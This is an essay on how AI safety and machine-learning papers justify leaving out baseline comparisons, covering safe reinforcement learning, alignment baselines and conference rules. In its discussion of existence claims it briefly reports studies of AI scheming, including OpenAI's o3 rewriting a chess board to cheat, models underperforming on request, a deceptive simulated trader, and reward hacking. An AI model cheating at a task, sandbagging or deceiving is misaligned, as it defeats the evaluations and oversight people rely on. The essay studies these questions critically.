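# How AI safety papers justify leaving out comparisons, and whether readers are misled

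## What comparisons do in a safety paper

AI safety research looks for ways to build AI systems that do not cause harm. Many safety papers propose a training method, measure how safely the resulting system behaves, and compare the results with those of other methods, called baselines. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a baseline as a model used as a reference point for how well another, typically more complex, model performs. Safety researchers also use the word for a condition, such as the same model before any safety training, or for the rate at which something would happen by chance.

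No paper compares its method with every alternative. Authors often explain an omission by saying that the other method does not apply to the problem, that it takes too many resources to run, or that the question is outside the paper's scope. How much an omission matters to readers depends on what the paper claims.

### Three kinds of claim

A comparative claim ranks methods, so it needs a test against the strongest available alternative under the same conditions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults that the humans addressed. Chen and colleagues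 concede that this comparison falls short of the standard, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. They therefore decline to call it a direct comparison, although the paper could not have made any claim about humans without it.

An existence claim is more modest, since it is only a claim that something can happen or that someone can do it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin, so they had kept their skill but pursued the wrong goal. An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so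 the researchers worked out how often an agent would do so if it could not see the coin. The trained agents missed the coin less often than such an agent would, which means they were not wholly indifferent to it. The claim needs this comparison with chance, and the argument does not involve a rival training algorithm.

These agents all learned by a single algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard way of training an agent by reward. One algorithm is enough to show that the failure occurs. If the paper had claimed that PPO is less prone to the failure than other algorithms, it would have needed runs of those algorithms to support the claim. The researchers did run the comparison needed to show that their remedy helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, compared with training that never moved it. To call this the best remedy,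 they would have needed to test other remedies too.

A claim that something exists can stand without a comparison to rivals, but it still needs a control condition, and safety papers do not always include one. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. People were impressed when a chimpanzee signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had estimated how often such pairs of signs would occur by chance. They find the same gap in a study of models that cheat at chess, which counted unexpected moves as possible hacks, although a model that simply plays badly also makes unexpected moves. They accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, because it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. In another study, models underperformed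 on a test after researchers told them to, which could simply show that models follow instructions.

An existence claim also doesn't establish how often something happens. Summerfield and colleagues quote one group who observed deception in a simulated stock trader, called it an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about its likelihood. Later writers can easily drop that caveat when they cite the result. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) likewise makes an existence claim with the "can" in its title. It tests consistency training procedures on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned, for instance by training them on examples of reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing what the task intended. The relevant comparison for this claim is with the same model before the procedure, but that comparison doesn't establish how often the procedure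 would harm ordinary models.

A guarantee claim states that a method satisfies some safety property under stated assumptions. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train robot controllers that provably never leave a set of safe states. Their system keeps a backup controller that can always steer the robot back to a small region already certified as safe, and it replaces any proposed action that would prevent this return with the nearest action that allows it. The proof assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic, so the designer can compute exactly what each action will do. A reader should therefore check whether the proof is right and whether the assumption holds for the robot in question, since comparisons with other methods don't affect whether the theorem is true.

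Other guarantees need different evidence. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does not require known dynamics. It proves a limit on expected harm that depends only on the accuracy of a learned estimator of future cost, so the useful evidence is about the estimator's error.

One paper can make several of these claims. Yun and colleagues also report that their method outperforms every baseline on two control tasks, and that claim needs comparisons even though their theorem does not. Whether there are enough baselines therefore has to be judged for each claim, not for the paper as a whole. *Position* (2026) similarly asks authors across machine learning to match the strength of a claim to the strength of its evidence.

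### Return, cost and the multiplier

Much of the evidence on missing comparisons comes from safe reinforcement learning (safe RL). In ordinary reinforcement learning an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Safe RL adds a second signal, cost, which records harm. The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Write J_R(π) for the total reward, or return, that a policy π earns on average, and J_C(π) for the total cost it incurs on average. In both totals, later steps usually count for slightly less. The problem is then:

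maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The number d is the cost limit. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs a cost of 1 at each step in which it does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard. The paper's experiments set d at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so a policy that satisfies the constraint can still act unsafely in 2.5% of steps. Single episodes can exceed the limit because it applies to an average. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists stricter versions of the constraint, including one that requires the total cost to stay under the limit with a given probability.

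Lagrangian methods fold the constraint into a single objective:

maximise J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for cost. If λ is too low, the agent earns more by breaking the limit and learns to break it. If λ is too high, the agent becomes overly cautious and earns little; Ray and colleagues warn that under a severe penalty it may learn nothing. Researchers can't calculate the right λ beforehand from the desired level of safety. Some fix λ by hand and try many values. Most adjust it during training by adding a small multiple of J_C(π) − d after each round, so that λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls once it is inside. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that the policy may violate the limit while λ is still adapting.

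*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method of the same name, CPO. At each update, CPO considers only policies that are close to the current one and have an estimated cost within the limit d, and it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. It does not carry a penalty weight on cost over from one update to the next.

CPO came with a guarantee claim, "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", and the word "near" carries a good deal of weight. Achiam and colleagues prove that after an update the cost is at most

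d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits the size of the update, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later steps less weight. ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose the next action. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the theorem allows the cost to exceed its limit by about 1,400 times ε. Small updates tend to keep ε small, so the actual violation may be far below this, but the theorem doesn't rule out violations. This is why Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can write that methods of this family give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, while CPO's inventors advertise a guarantee. In practice, CPO also only approximates the update in the theorem, and when Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, reran it, it exceeded the cost limit on nearly all their tasks.

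When a paper reports both return and cost, "better" becomes ambiguous. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the simple update of λ described above with a variant, known as PID control, that also reacts directly to the size of the current violation. On a task in which a robot drives to goals around hazards, with a cost limit of 10, the simple update reached a return of 6.62 at a cost of 9.06, while PID control reached 22.34 at a cost of 27.47. PID control therefore achieved more than three times the return but far exceeded the cost limit. Ray and colleagues propose ranking any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it. Among agents that keep it, one beats another only if it does better on return or on cost over the whole of training and no worse on the other. By that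 rule the simple update wins here. The rule is sensible, but it is a convention, and readers can't apply it when a paper prints only a return curve.

The choice of cost limit can also affect which method scores higher. Spoor and colleagues ran another task at two limits, and both updates stayed within the limit each time. The simple update had the higher return at a limit of 10 (42.43 against 41.30), while PID control had the higher return at 25 (46.10 against 41.80). The spread between training runs was often larger than these gaps, so this one reversal proves little, but neither way of adjusting λ was consistently better across eight tasks. A paper that reports only one cost limit therefore also leaves out a comparison, even if its table includes every rival method.

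### Baselines in alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems, today mostly language models, behave as people intend. It has no formula as settled as the CMDP, and its baselines are a more mixed lot. The commonest is the untrained model, meaning the model as it stood before the new method touched it. Chen and colleagues build it into their scale:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

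A method scores 0 if it leaves the model as it was, 1 if it reaches a perfect result, and below 0 if it makes matters worse. This comparison with the original model can show that the training had an effect, but not that it did more than a sentence of instructions would have done. To show that, a paper needs a prompt as its baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the wanted behaviour, is a more demanding baseline, followed by earlier methods built for the same purpose and, as above, the ideas of human researchers.

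Simple baselines can be hard to beat. *AxBench* (2025) used prompting and fine-tuning as baselines for steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept. It reported that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into features a person can label. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that the test had underrated sparse autoencoders. With a different procedure for selecting and labelling features, their autoencoders came close to the benchmark's figure for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning. *AxBench* had included the baselines, but the comparison still came out differently when the autoencoders were set up more carefully.

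### Missing comparisons and weak ones

An omitted comparison is one that bears on a paper's claim but that the paper does not report. Sometimes the authors name the missing method and explain why they left it out, so readers can check whether it really is inapplicable or too expensive. If the authors don't mention the method, only readers who already know the field will notice that it is missing, and newcomers will assume the table includes every competing method.

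A weak baseline is a different fault from a missing comparison. The table looks complete, but the rival is outdated, poorly tuned, or otherwise easier to beat than the best version available. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026), an audit from engineering design, checks whether the two sides reach equal quality or get equal computing effort, and whether there is evidence that the older method ran inefficiently. The same checks would work for safety papers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that authors usually choose the competitors and rescore them themselves, which gives them the opportunity to use a weak baseline. It cites a review from computational physics in which 60 of 76 papers that claimed a speed advantage for machine learning had underreported the conventional methods they compared against.

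A paper can disclose that a comparison is weak as well as that one is missing. When Ray and colleagues tested CPO, they disclosed that they had left out a learned predictor of failures that its inventors had used. They also warned that their hand-tuning did not show the best that each type of algorithm could do. A reader of that paper therefore knows that CPO might do better than the table shows. The two sides disagree about whether readers remember this when they repeat the ranking.

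People who defend leaving out comparisons argue that readers have what they need if authors name the missing methods and explain why they are missing. They add that running every competing method would waste effort on comparisons the claim does not require. Critics argue that authors tend to leave out the methods most likely to beat their own, and that a sentence of explanation does not undo the impression left by a table in which the new method comes first.

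## The case for leaving a comparison out when the reason is given

Defenders of disclosed omissions argue that a fair comparison takes a lot of work. Somebody has to implement the other method, tune it and run it enough times to average out luck, and the result only helps readers if they can tell why one method did better. If the other method had less information or poor settings, its score can mislead readers more than a plain statement that nobody ran it. An author who names the missing method and gives an honest reason may therefore serve readers better than one who reports unfair comparisons.

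Giving a reason justifies leaving out a comparison only if the reason is true and the paper's claim doesn't depend on the missing result. The three usual reasons are that the comparison is inapplicable, infeasible or out of scope, and readers need to check different things for each.

### Inapplicable: the other method needs something the new one lacks

A city that wants a better traffic light controller cannot let a learning algorithm cause jams while it experiments. Dey, Pendurkar and colleagues (2022), in *A Joint Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reduced Baseline Regret*, propose a method for problems of this kind, called JIRL. It keeps the existing controller running beside a learning agent. At each step the controller proposes an action, and the agent acts on its own choice only when it is fairly certain and stays close to what the controller would do. The researchers measure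 harm during training as regret, the reward lost relative to the controller:

regret = E[ Σ max(r_controller − r_agent, 0) ]

Steps where the agent does better than the controller do not offset steps where it does worse. The researchers call the controller the "baseline policy", but it is part of their method, not a competing one.

Many safe RL methods keep an agent within explicit safety constraints, but Dey and colleagues don't compare JIRL with any of them. They explain that these methods need either at least one safe action in every state the agent can reach or a model that predicts which actions lead to unavoidable violations. They write that JIRL "doesn't assume access to explicit safety constraints or the model of the environment".

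This is a good reason in the traffic light example. Shielding, one of the excluded approaches, blocks unsafe actions before the agent can take them, so somebody has to specify which signal changes are unsafe in which traffic. If the city has no such specification, shielding can't be run. The researchers could write one themselves, but the result would then depend largely on how well they wrote it.

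Dey and colleagues give a similar reason for setting aside earlier methods that come with a proven limit on regret. Some of these require the existing controller to act randomly enough to try the best actions now and then, and another requires the designer to know how wrong a learned model is. Dey and colleagues argue that no limit is possible without an assumption of this kind. They treat a slot machine as a control problem with a single state, in which pulling each arm is an action. A limit on regret that held for every control problem would then hold for every slot machine, and earlier work had proved that no such limit exists. The excluded methods therefore get their guarantees from information that JIRL does not use, and JIRL offers no guarantee.

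Unequal information makes a comparison harder to interpret. If researchers claim that their technique is better, the rival should have the same information, since otherwise the gain may come from the information alone. A rival without the information is the right comparison when the claim is that a new source of information is useful. Dey and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison. JIRL cut regret by a factor of between 8 and 400, depending on the task, compared with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm that had no access to the controller. They also tested two algorithms that started from an imitation of the controller: PPO and its older relative Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which also limits the size of each update. JIRL cut regret by a factor of between 2 and 21 compared with the better of these on each task.

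When a competing method lacks information it needs, researchers can often supply it, as Dey and colleagues did in the comparison with imitation. "Inapplicable" is a valid reason for leaving a method out only when they can't do this without changing the problem. A reader can check by listing what each method needs and seeing whether the experiments already contained it. Four of the five tasks in this paper ran in simulators, and a simulator is a model of the environment, so some of the model-based methods might have run there, with a note that they had an advantage. Leaving them out is still reasonable for a claim about systems that nobody can model.

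The reason also fits some excluded methods better than others. Dey and colleagues cite CPO among the constraint-based methods, but CPO doesn't need a known safe action in each state or a model. It does need a cost signal and a cost limit, which their tasks did not provide. Researchers can sometimes convert one kind of safety constraint into another, however.

The same paper has one omission that this reasoning doesn't cover. Dey and colleagues leave out the PPO and TRPO results on the two lane-following tasks, one in a driving simulator and one with a small physical car, because neither method reached the existing controller's level. The table has "NA" in both places. But the methods did apply, since the researchers ran them, and poor performance is still a result. The missing numbers would probably have favoured JIRL, so there is little reason for suspicion, but readers can't tell how large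 the advantage was. The caption nonetheless describes JIRL's advantage as statistically significant "in all the domains".

### Infeasible: the comparison would take too much

Claims about computing time are easier to check, because a reader can often do the arithmetic. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) is a safe RL benchmark built from the video game Doom, with six tasks at three difficulty levels and an agent that sees only the screen. Tomilin and colleagues trained each agent for 500 million steps, which took about two hours on a server with one high-end graphics processor, and repeated every experiment five times. At that rate, testing one more method on all 18 combinations of task and level would take 90 runs and about 180 hours, or about seven and a half days on the same machine.

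Most laboratories can manage that, but it covers only one setting of the method. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) compared five algorithms on 16 simulated robot tasks and searched over a grid of settings for every algorithm. It used four runs per setting on each task, so each extra setting of one algorithm takes 64 runs. The search was needed because no single setting kept safety violations under control across all the tasks. Researchers who add a rival without such a search are likely to get a weak baseline.

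The best argument for accepting infeasibility as a reason is that researchers with a small budget may have to choose between a badly tuned competing method and no comparison at all. Readers tend to take numbers in a table at face value, so results from a badly tuned method can leave them with a false ranking. Researchers avoid this if they write instead that they couldn't afford to tune the method.

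Tomilin and colleagues included one baseline without fully tuning it. The baseline treats cost as negative reward with a fixed weight, so it is a Lagrangian method with a hand-set multiplier. They explain that finding the right weight "requires manual tuning through a time-consuming and costly trial-and-error process". The main experiments use a weight of 1, which they call an arbitrary choice, and an appendix reports four weights on the easiest level. In a task where the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones, raising the weight from 0.1 to 2 reduced the return from 94.94 to zero and the cost from 50.49 to 0.03. A reader who knows this will not assume that the main table shows the best result a fixed penalty can achieve.

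A comparison can also be difficult when the earlier method has no public code. NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine learning conferences, encourages authors to submit code that others can run, but accepts specialised hardware or paid-for software as a reason for not doing so. Later researchers may then have to rebuild the method from its description. If their version performs badly, nobody can tell whether the method or the rebuilding is at fault. A reader can check whether working code was public when the later researchers did their experiments, and whether other groups had run the method by then.

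Closed models, which companies offer as a service without releasing the weights, are a common problem in research on language models. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main conferences on language technology, tells reviewers that asking for a comparison with one is "only reasonable if it directly bears on the claim the authors are making". It points out that a closed model may have seen the test questions in training, and that outsiders know too little about these models to interpret the result. In alignment research, the fact that a model is closed justifies leaving out only some baselines. Without the weights, researchers can't steer a model's internal activity or run their own training procedure on it, but they can still give it a prompt, so this reason doesn't justify leaving out a prompt baseline.

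Comparisons with people can take more resources than any other kind. Chen and colleagues published a comparison between AI agents and human safety researchers that was openly unequal. An equal one would have taken far more of each person's time. The unequal comparison is still more useful to a reader than none.

A comparison can be called infeasible only if it would take a lot of resources relative to what the researchers used on their own method. Researchers who tried fifty settings of their own algorithm can hardly say that trying five settings of a rival was infeasible. Readers can check this if the paper reports how much tuning each method received. They can also ask whether a smaller test would have answered the question, such as one level of difficulty instead of three, or one model instead of several.

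### Out of scope: the paper asks a different question

Unsafe behaviour does no harm in some kinds of training. A simulated robot can crash a thousand times, for example, as long as the finished controller is safe on a real machine. Gronauer relies on this when measuring safety only at the end of training. The software could also measure safety during training, but Gronauer writes that this "lies outside the scope of this work".

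Ray and colleagues count the cost an agent accumulates throughout training when they rank algorithms. Gronauer leaves this out and ranks algorithms by their final return, provided that their final cost is within the limit. By this measure, a Lagrangian version of TRPO beat three other constrained algorithms, including CPO, on 10 of the 16 tasks. An engineer who trains in simulation can use that result directly, but one who must train on a physical robot can't, because the winning algorithm may have done more damage during training.

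Gronauer states the restriction in the introduction, repeats it where the metrics appear, and gives the reason for it. The graphs also plot cost throughout training, so a reader who cares about safety during learning can get a rough idea of what the ranking leaves out. This is about as good as a scope exclusion gets, because Gronauer knows who can use the result and tells other readers where to look.

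Tomilin and colleagues leave out methods for a different reason. All six of their baselines build on PPO, although several of the safety techniques also work with other learning algorithms. They kept to PPO partly because the PPO versions had done better on earlier benchmarks, and partly "not to compare apples with oranges". If one safety technique runs on PPO and another on TRPO, a difference in score may come from the learning algorithm rather than the safety technique.

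Their own figures support the worry. With no safety technique, PPO earned at least as much reward as TRPO on all six tasks at the easiest level, and on one of them TRPO earned about a third less. The comparison by Dey and colleagues has this weakness, since they ran JIRL on SAC but the baselines on PPO or TRPO. On the pendulum task, the baseline that learned from the controller had more regret than plain SAC, which did not use the controller, so part of JIRL's advantage there may come from SAC.

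Keeping the learning algorithm fixed is therefore a sensible design, but it limits the conclusion to that algorithm, and the limit matters here. In an appendix, Tomilin and colleagues report TRPO versions of two Lagrangian methods, the simple multiplier update and PID control. The table gives the return on each task at the easiest level, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | PPO, simple update | PPO, PID control | TRPO, simple update | TRPO, PID control |
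|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 7.51 (52.41) | 8.99 (49.79) | 4.06 (48.61) | 0.36 (8.18) |
| Volcanic Venture | 42.40 (52.00) | 45.23 (50.53) | 30.48 (49.91) | 23.81 (50.93) |
| Remedy Rush | 36.37 (5.25) | 38.19 (4.90) | 21.69 (4.98) | 10.36 (4.54) |
| Collateral Damage | 29.09 (5.61) | 43.27 (5.03) | 31.63 (7.28) | 34.74 (10.13) |
| Precipice Plunge | 147.24 (44.96) | 231.53 (43.91) | 177.93 (309.16) | 172.87 (299.46) |
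| Detonator's Dilemma | 21.49 (5.62) | 26.51 (5.25) | 16.84 (6.85) | 12.81 (6.84) |

PID control gets more reward than the simple update on all six tasks with PPO, but less on five of them with TRPO. Tomilin and colleagues describe the safety techniques as independent of the learning algorithm, and in the main text they call PID control arguably the most effective method on the benchmark. The results in the appendix suggest that this is true for PPO but perhaps not for other algorithms. The evidence isn't strong, because the shared settings came from a PPO implementation and the TRPO versions may be badly tuned. Still, the apples-and-oranges rule was meant to protect the ranking of safety techniques, and that ranking changes with the learning algorithm.

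The results in the appendix also contradict the researchers' summary of them. The researchers write that the TRPO versions meet the safety threshold and consistently earn less. But on Precipice Plunge, the task with the cave, those versions had a cost of about 300, while the PPO versions, which the researchers say keep close to the threshold, had a cost of about 44. On two tasks, the TRPO version of the simple update also earned more than the PPO version, though at a higher cost. Readers can find these errors only because the researchers printed the numbers, which is a strong reason to report a side comparison somewhere, even when it is too rough for the main table.

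The same paper restricts its main results to one kind of constraint. Researchers have formulated safety in many ways, and Tomilin and colleagues use a limit on average cost "for the scope of this paper and our experiments." In the appendix they try hard constraints, where a single violation ends the episode or brings a severe penalty. The simple Lagrangian method then earned almost no reward on five of the six tasks, because the agent became too cautious to explore. It learned to do the task safely only in the cave. Without the scope statement's warning that the main results use a limit on average cost, they would badly mislead a reader who needs a system that never violates its constraint.

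A scope exclusion is valid when the omitted question is separate from the paper's claim. The simplest check is to reread the abstract and conclusion with the restriction in mind. Gronauer's conclusions about the algorithms concern trained policies, which is what the experiments measured. Tomilin and colleagues conclude that current state-of-the-art safe RL methods struggle to learn complex behaviour under safety constraints. Their main experiments covered methods built on a single learning algorithm, so this conclusion is wider than the scope they set.

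### What conferences and journals allow

The rules of the field often allow authors to leave out a comparison. The large machine learning conferences don't require comparisons with work that appeared shortly before the deadline, since there isn't time to test a method that came out last week. The conferences differ on what counts as recent and on how they treat preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review.

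ICLR had the most generous rule for its 2026 conference. It excused authors from comparing with papers published at a peer-reviewed venue within two months of the deadline, and with any paper available only as a preprint, however old. Reviewers could mention such work, but "the lack of such comparisons cannot be a basis for rejection". NeurIPS treats preprints like any other paper. Its cut-off for 2026 was 1 March, but it still expected authors to discuss later work and compare with it "to the degree feasible". ICML also uses a two-month window, and asks reviewers to follow the habits of the subfield when deciding whether a paper should have compared with older preprints.

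| Venue | Work too recent to require comparison | Treatment of preprints |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Published within two months of the deadline | Authors need not compare with them |
| NeurIPS 2026 | Online after 1 March 2026 | Same rule as for published papers |
| ICML 2026 | Public for less than two months at the deadline | Depends on the subfield |
| ACL Rolling Review | Published less than three months before the deadline | Reviewers may suggest them |

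This difference can affect whether a paper is accepted. Suppose a company describes a new safety training method in a preprint and never sends it to a journal or conference. A year later, another group submits a paper on a competing method. Under the 2026 rules, ICLR reviewers could not reject the group's paper for ignoring the company's method, but NeurIPS reviewers could. These rules serve a good purpose by protecting authors from unfair rejection, but following them doesn't make a comparative claim true. An author who relies on them should still avoid writing that the new method beats all earlier ones.

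Reviewer guidance goes further and discourages demands for comparisons that a claim doesn't need. ACL Rolling Review reminds reviewers that one can always think of another experiment, and that a paper needs only "sufficient evidence for the claim that the authors are making". Reviewers can suggest further experiments but shouldn't reject a paper for lacking them. If they think a particular comparison is essential, they have to justify it, and they should name the methods they want instead of complaining that recent baselines are missing. Authors also don't have to beat the best existing result unless they claim to. This guidance addresses a real problem, because reviewers complain about baselines very often, sometimes by reflex.

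NeurIPS also adjusts its standards to the type of contribution. A theory paper "shouldn't be penalized for lacking experiments", which fits what a guarantee claim requires. A paper can also present a new and ambitious idea that is too broad for one paper to test fully, but it must still support its claims strongly. Under the same guidance, a paper that proposes a new method for a practical need should compare it with the approaches practitioners already use, including those without machine learning. A safety paper written for robot engineers would therefore need a comparison that a theory paper could leave out.

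The principle behind these rules is clearest in *Acceptance Criteria*, from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). Its most important question for reviewers is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims. If it doesn't, the authors can run more experiments or "adjust (reduce) their claims". A group that lacks the resources to test its method against three rivals can therefore still publish, as long as it claims only that the method works and not that it works best. This is the most defensible case for omission, because authors must limit their claims in return. A paper that explained why the rivals were missing but still claimed to beat them would not meet the standard.

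ICML says that when a paper has missed relevant earlier work, reviewers should consider whether including it would change the paper's conclusions. This test works for any of the three reasons. Including the work usually wouldn't change an existence claim, but whether it would change a comparative claim is often impossible to know without running the missing experiment.

NeurIPS and ICML also tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and not to punish them for it. Without such a policy, an author who admits leaving out a competing method gives reviewers a reason to reject the paper that they might not have found themselves. NeurIPS asks the senior reviewers who oversee each paper to distinguish critical missing baselines from unreasonable requests for experiments, and warns that new approaches can't be expected to match the best results at first.

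Conferences limit the main text to a few pages, so side comparisons and the reasons for leaving others out tend to end up in appendices, as the TRPO results did. ICLR tells authors that reviewers for its 2027 conference don't have to read appendices, and NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review have similar rules. An author can therefore give the reasons for every omission and still have the paper accepted by reviewers who haven't read them.

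## The case that omitted comparisons flatter new methods

Even if every reason a paper gives for leaving out a comparison is true, critics can still distrust its results table. The people who invent a method also choose which methods to compare it with, and they usually need a good result to publish. Almost any rival has some feature that would justify leaving it out, such as needing a model of the environment, having no public code, or using a different learning algorithm. Authors can therefore leave out the rivals they expect to lose to and usually give a valid reason for doing so.

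Leaving out comparisons can triple a new method's chance of coming first. Suppose a new method and four rivals are equally good, so that luck alone decides the order of their scores. The new method will come first in one experiment out of five. If the authors drop any two rivals after seeing the scores, the new method can come first whenever no more than two rivals beat it, which happens in three experiments out of five. If journals and conferences accept only the wins, readers will see many papers in which new methods beat their rivals, although no method is better than any other.

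This error is baseline selection bias, in which a literature reaches wrong conclusions because authors choose comparisons that their method is likely to win. The reasons they give for omissions may all be true even when this bias is present, so it is more useful to check whether they applied a reason consistently. If they left out a strong rival because it had no public code, but rebuilt a weak one from its published description, the missing code was probably not the deciding reason. Omissions don't always flatter the new method, as the results missing from the JIRL paper showed.

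The argument also assumes that authors gain something when their method wins. Lin writes in *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines*, a 2018 opinion piece on search engine research, that a win is "pretty much a prerequisite" for publication at that field's top venues. Lin suspects confirmation bias rather than misconduct, since carefully tuning a competitor only shrinks the gain a researcher can report. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to a publication system in which the people who design an algorithm also certify that it is the best. They add that unpublished negative results can distort the overall picture of a field even if every published paper is flawless.

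The conferences' written rules count against the critics' case, since they don't require a new method to outperform existing ones for a paper to be accepted. The case therefore depends on what authors and reviewers do in practice, which several surveys have tried to measure.

### Choosing a weak rival and tuning a strong one badly

Leech and colleagues distinguish two ways of making a comparison too easy: "baseline hacking", where researchers seek out weaker or older competitors, and "baseline nerfing", where they pick a competitive method but put less work into tuning it than into tuning their own. As an example of baseline hacking, they point out that Anthropic compared its Claude 3 models with OpenAI's GPT-4 when the more powerful GPT-4 Turbo was already available. Google's launch of Gemini illustrates a variant of baseline nerfing, in which the rival uses a worse procedure to answer questions.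 Google compared Gemini's score on a mathematics test, obtained by majority vote over 32 answers, with a GPT-4 Turbo score obtained without such a vote.

A specialist can spot a missing or outdated competing method by reading the names in the table. Poor tuning is harder to notice, because the right method is listed and only its number is too low. Stated reasons for exclusions don't help readers detect it either, since the authors haven't excluded anything. Tomilin and colleagues were unusually open about this problem with their fixed penalty weight.

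Leech and colleagues say that poor tuning is plausibly accidental but that choosing weak baselines is not. The second judgment seems too harsh, because researchers who don't know a neighbouring field can pick a weak method from it in good faith. They also don't estimate how common any of the 44 practices in their catalogue is.

### Sixty weak baselines in 76 papers on fluid equations

The most detailed count comes from the computational physics review mentioned earlier, *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024). It covers papers that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and related problems. Engineers normally use standard numerical solvers, most of which divide space into a grid and compute an approximate answer. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A neural network trained on such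 answers may produce new ones faster, and McGreivy and Hakim think speed is the only advantage it is likely to have.

They set two rules for a fair comparison of speed. The first is to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Some authors had timed a less accurate network against the very accurate solver that produced their training data, but the solver itself would have run many times faster on a coarser grid, with lower accuracy. The second rule is to compare with an efficient solver for the equation, because a poor choice can be orders of magnitude slower than the best one.

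McGreivy and Hakim listed 358 candidate papers, partly by going through the publications of 258 researchers. They found 82 that compared the speed of a learned solver with that of a standard one. In 76 of these the authors claimed that the learned solver was faster, in four they reported that it was slower, and in two the results were similar or mixed. For each of the 76, McGreivy and Hakim took the paper's headline comparison, usually the number in the abstract, and judged it by both rules. When unsure, they generally marked a rule as satisfied. Even so, 60 of the 76 comparisons (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 were fair. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains.

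Some of the failures are hard to excuse. Three papers reported a comparison with a weaker solver in the abstract but left the comparison with a stronger one to the main text or an appendix. Another paper used a two-dimensional code as the baseline for a one-dimensional problem.

The two researchers then reran the headline comparison from ten papers against a stronger solver. They mostly chose highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems. The table gives each paper's citation count in July 2023 and the learned solver's speed relative to the standard solver, before and after the change.

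| Problem | Citations | Published result | Result with a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D incompressible flow | 941 | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 1D advection | 911 | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 2D incompressible flow | 429 | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| 1D Burgers' equation | 382 | 4–8 times fewer unknowns | 2–4 times fewer unknowns |
| 1D Burgers' equation | 230 | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
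| 2D incompressible flow | 124 | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 2D Poisson equation | 101 | Faster | 1,000 times slower |
| 1D Burgers' and wave equations | 87 | Much faster | 1,000 times slower |
| 1D Burgers' equation | 12 | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| 2D Poisson equation | 2 | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

The standard solver won in seven of the ten cases. In the first case, the published comparison used a grid of 64 by 64 cells, while the stronger solver needed only 7 by 7. Against the stronger solver, the learned solver's advantage fell from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 7.

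Even that smaller advantage leaves out the work of producing the training data and training the network. McGreivy and Hakim suggest that authors report how many times somebody must use the learned solver before it saves any time overall. If C is the time spent on data and training, t the time the standard solver takes for one answer and s the speed advantage, the number of uses N needed to break even follows from

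C + N · t/s = N · t

so N = C / (t − t/s). Suppose the learned solver takes 1 second per answer. Against a standard solver that takes 1,000 seconds, each use saves 999 seconds. Against one that takes 7 seconds, each use saves 6, so the learned solver needs about 167 times as many uses to repay its training. An engineer who trusted the published figure could easily train a network that never pays off.

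The reruns are strong evidence about those ten papers, but seven in ten is not an estimate of the rate across the whole field, because McGreivy and Hakim didn't choose the papers at random. The reruns also don't independently confirm the count of 60, since a successful rerun was one of the grounds for marking a paper as unfair.

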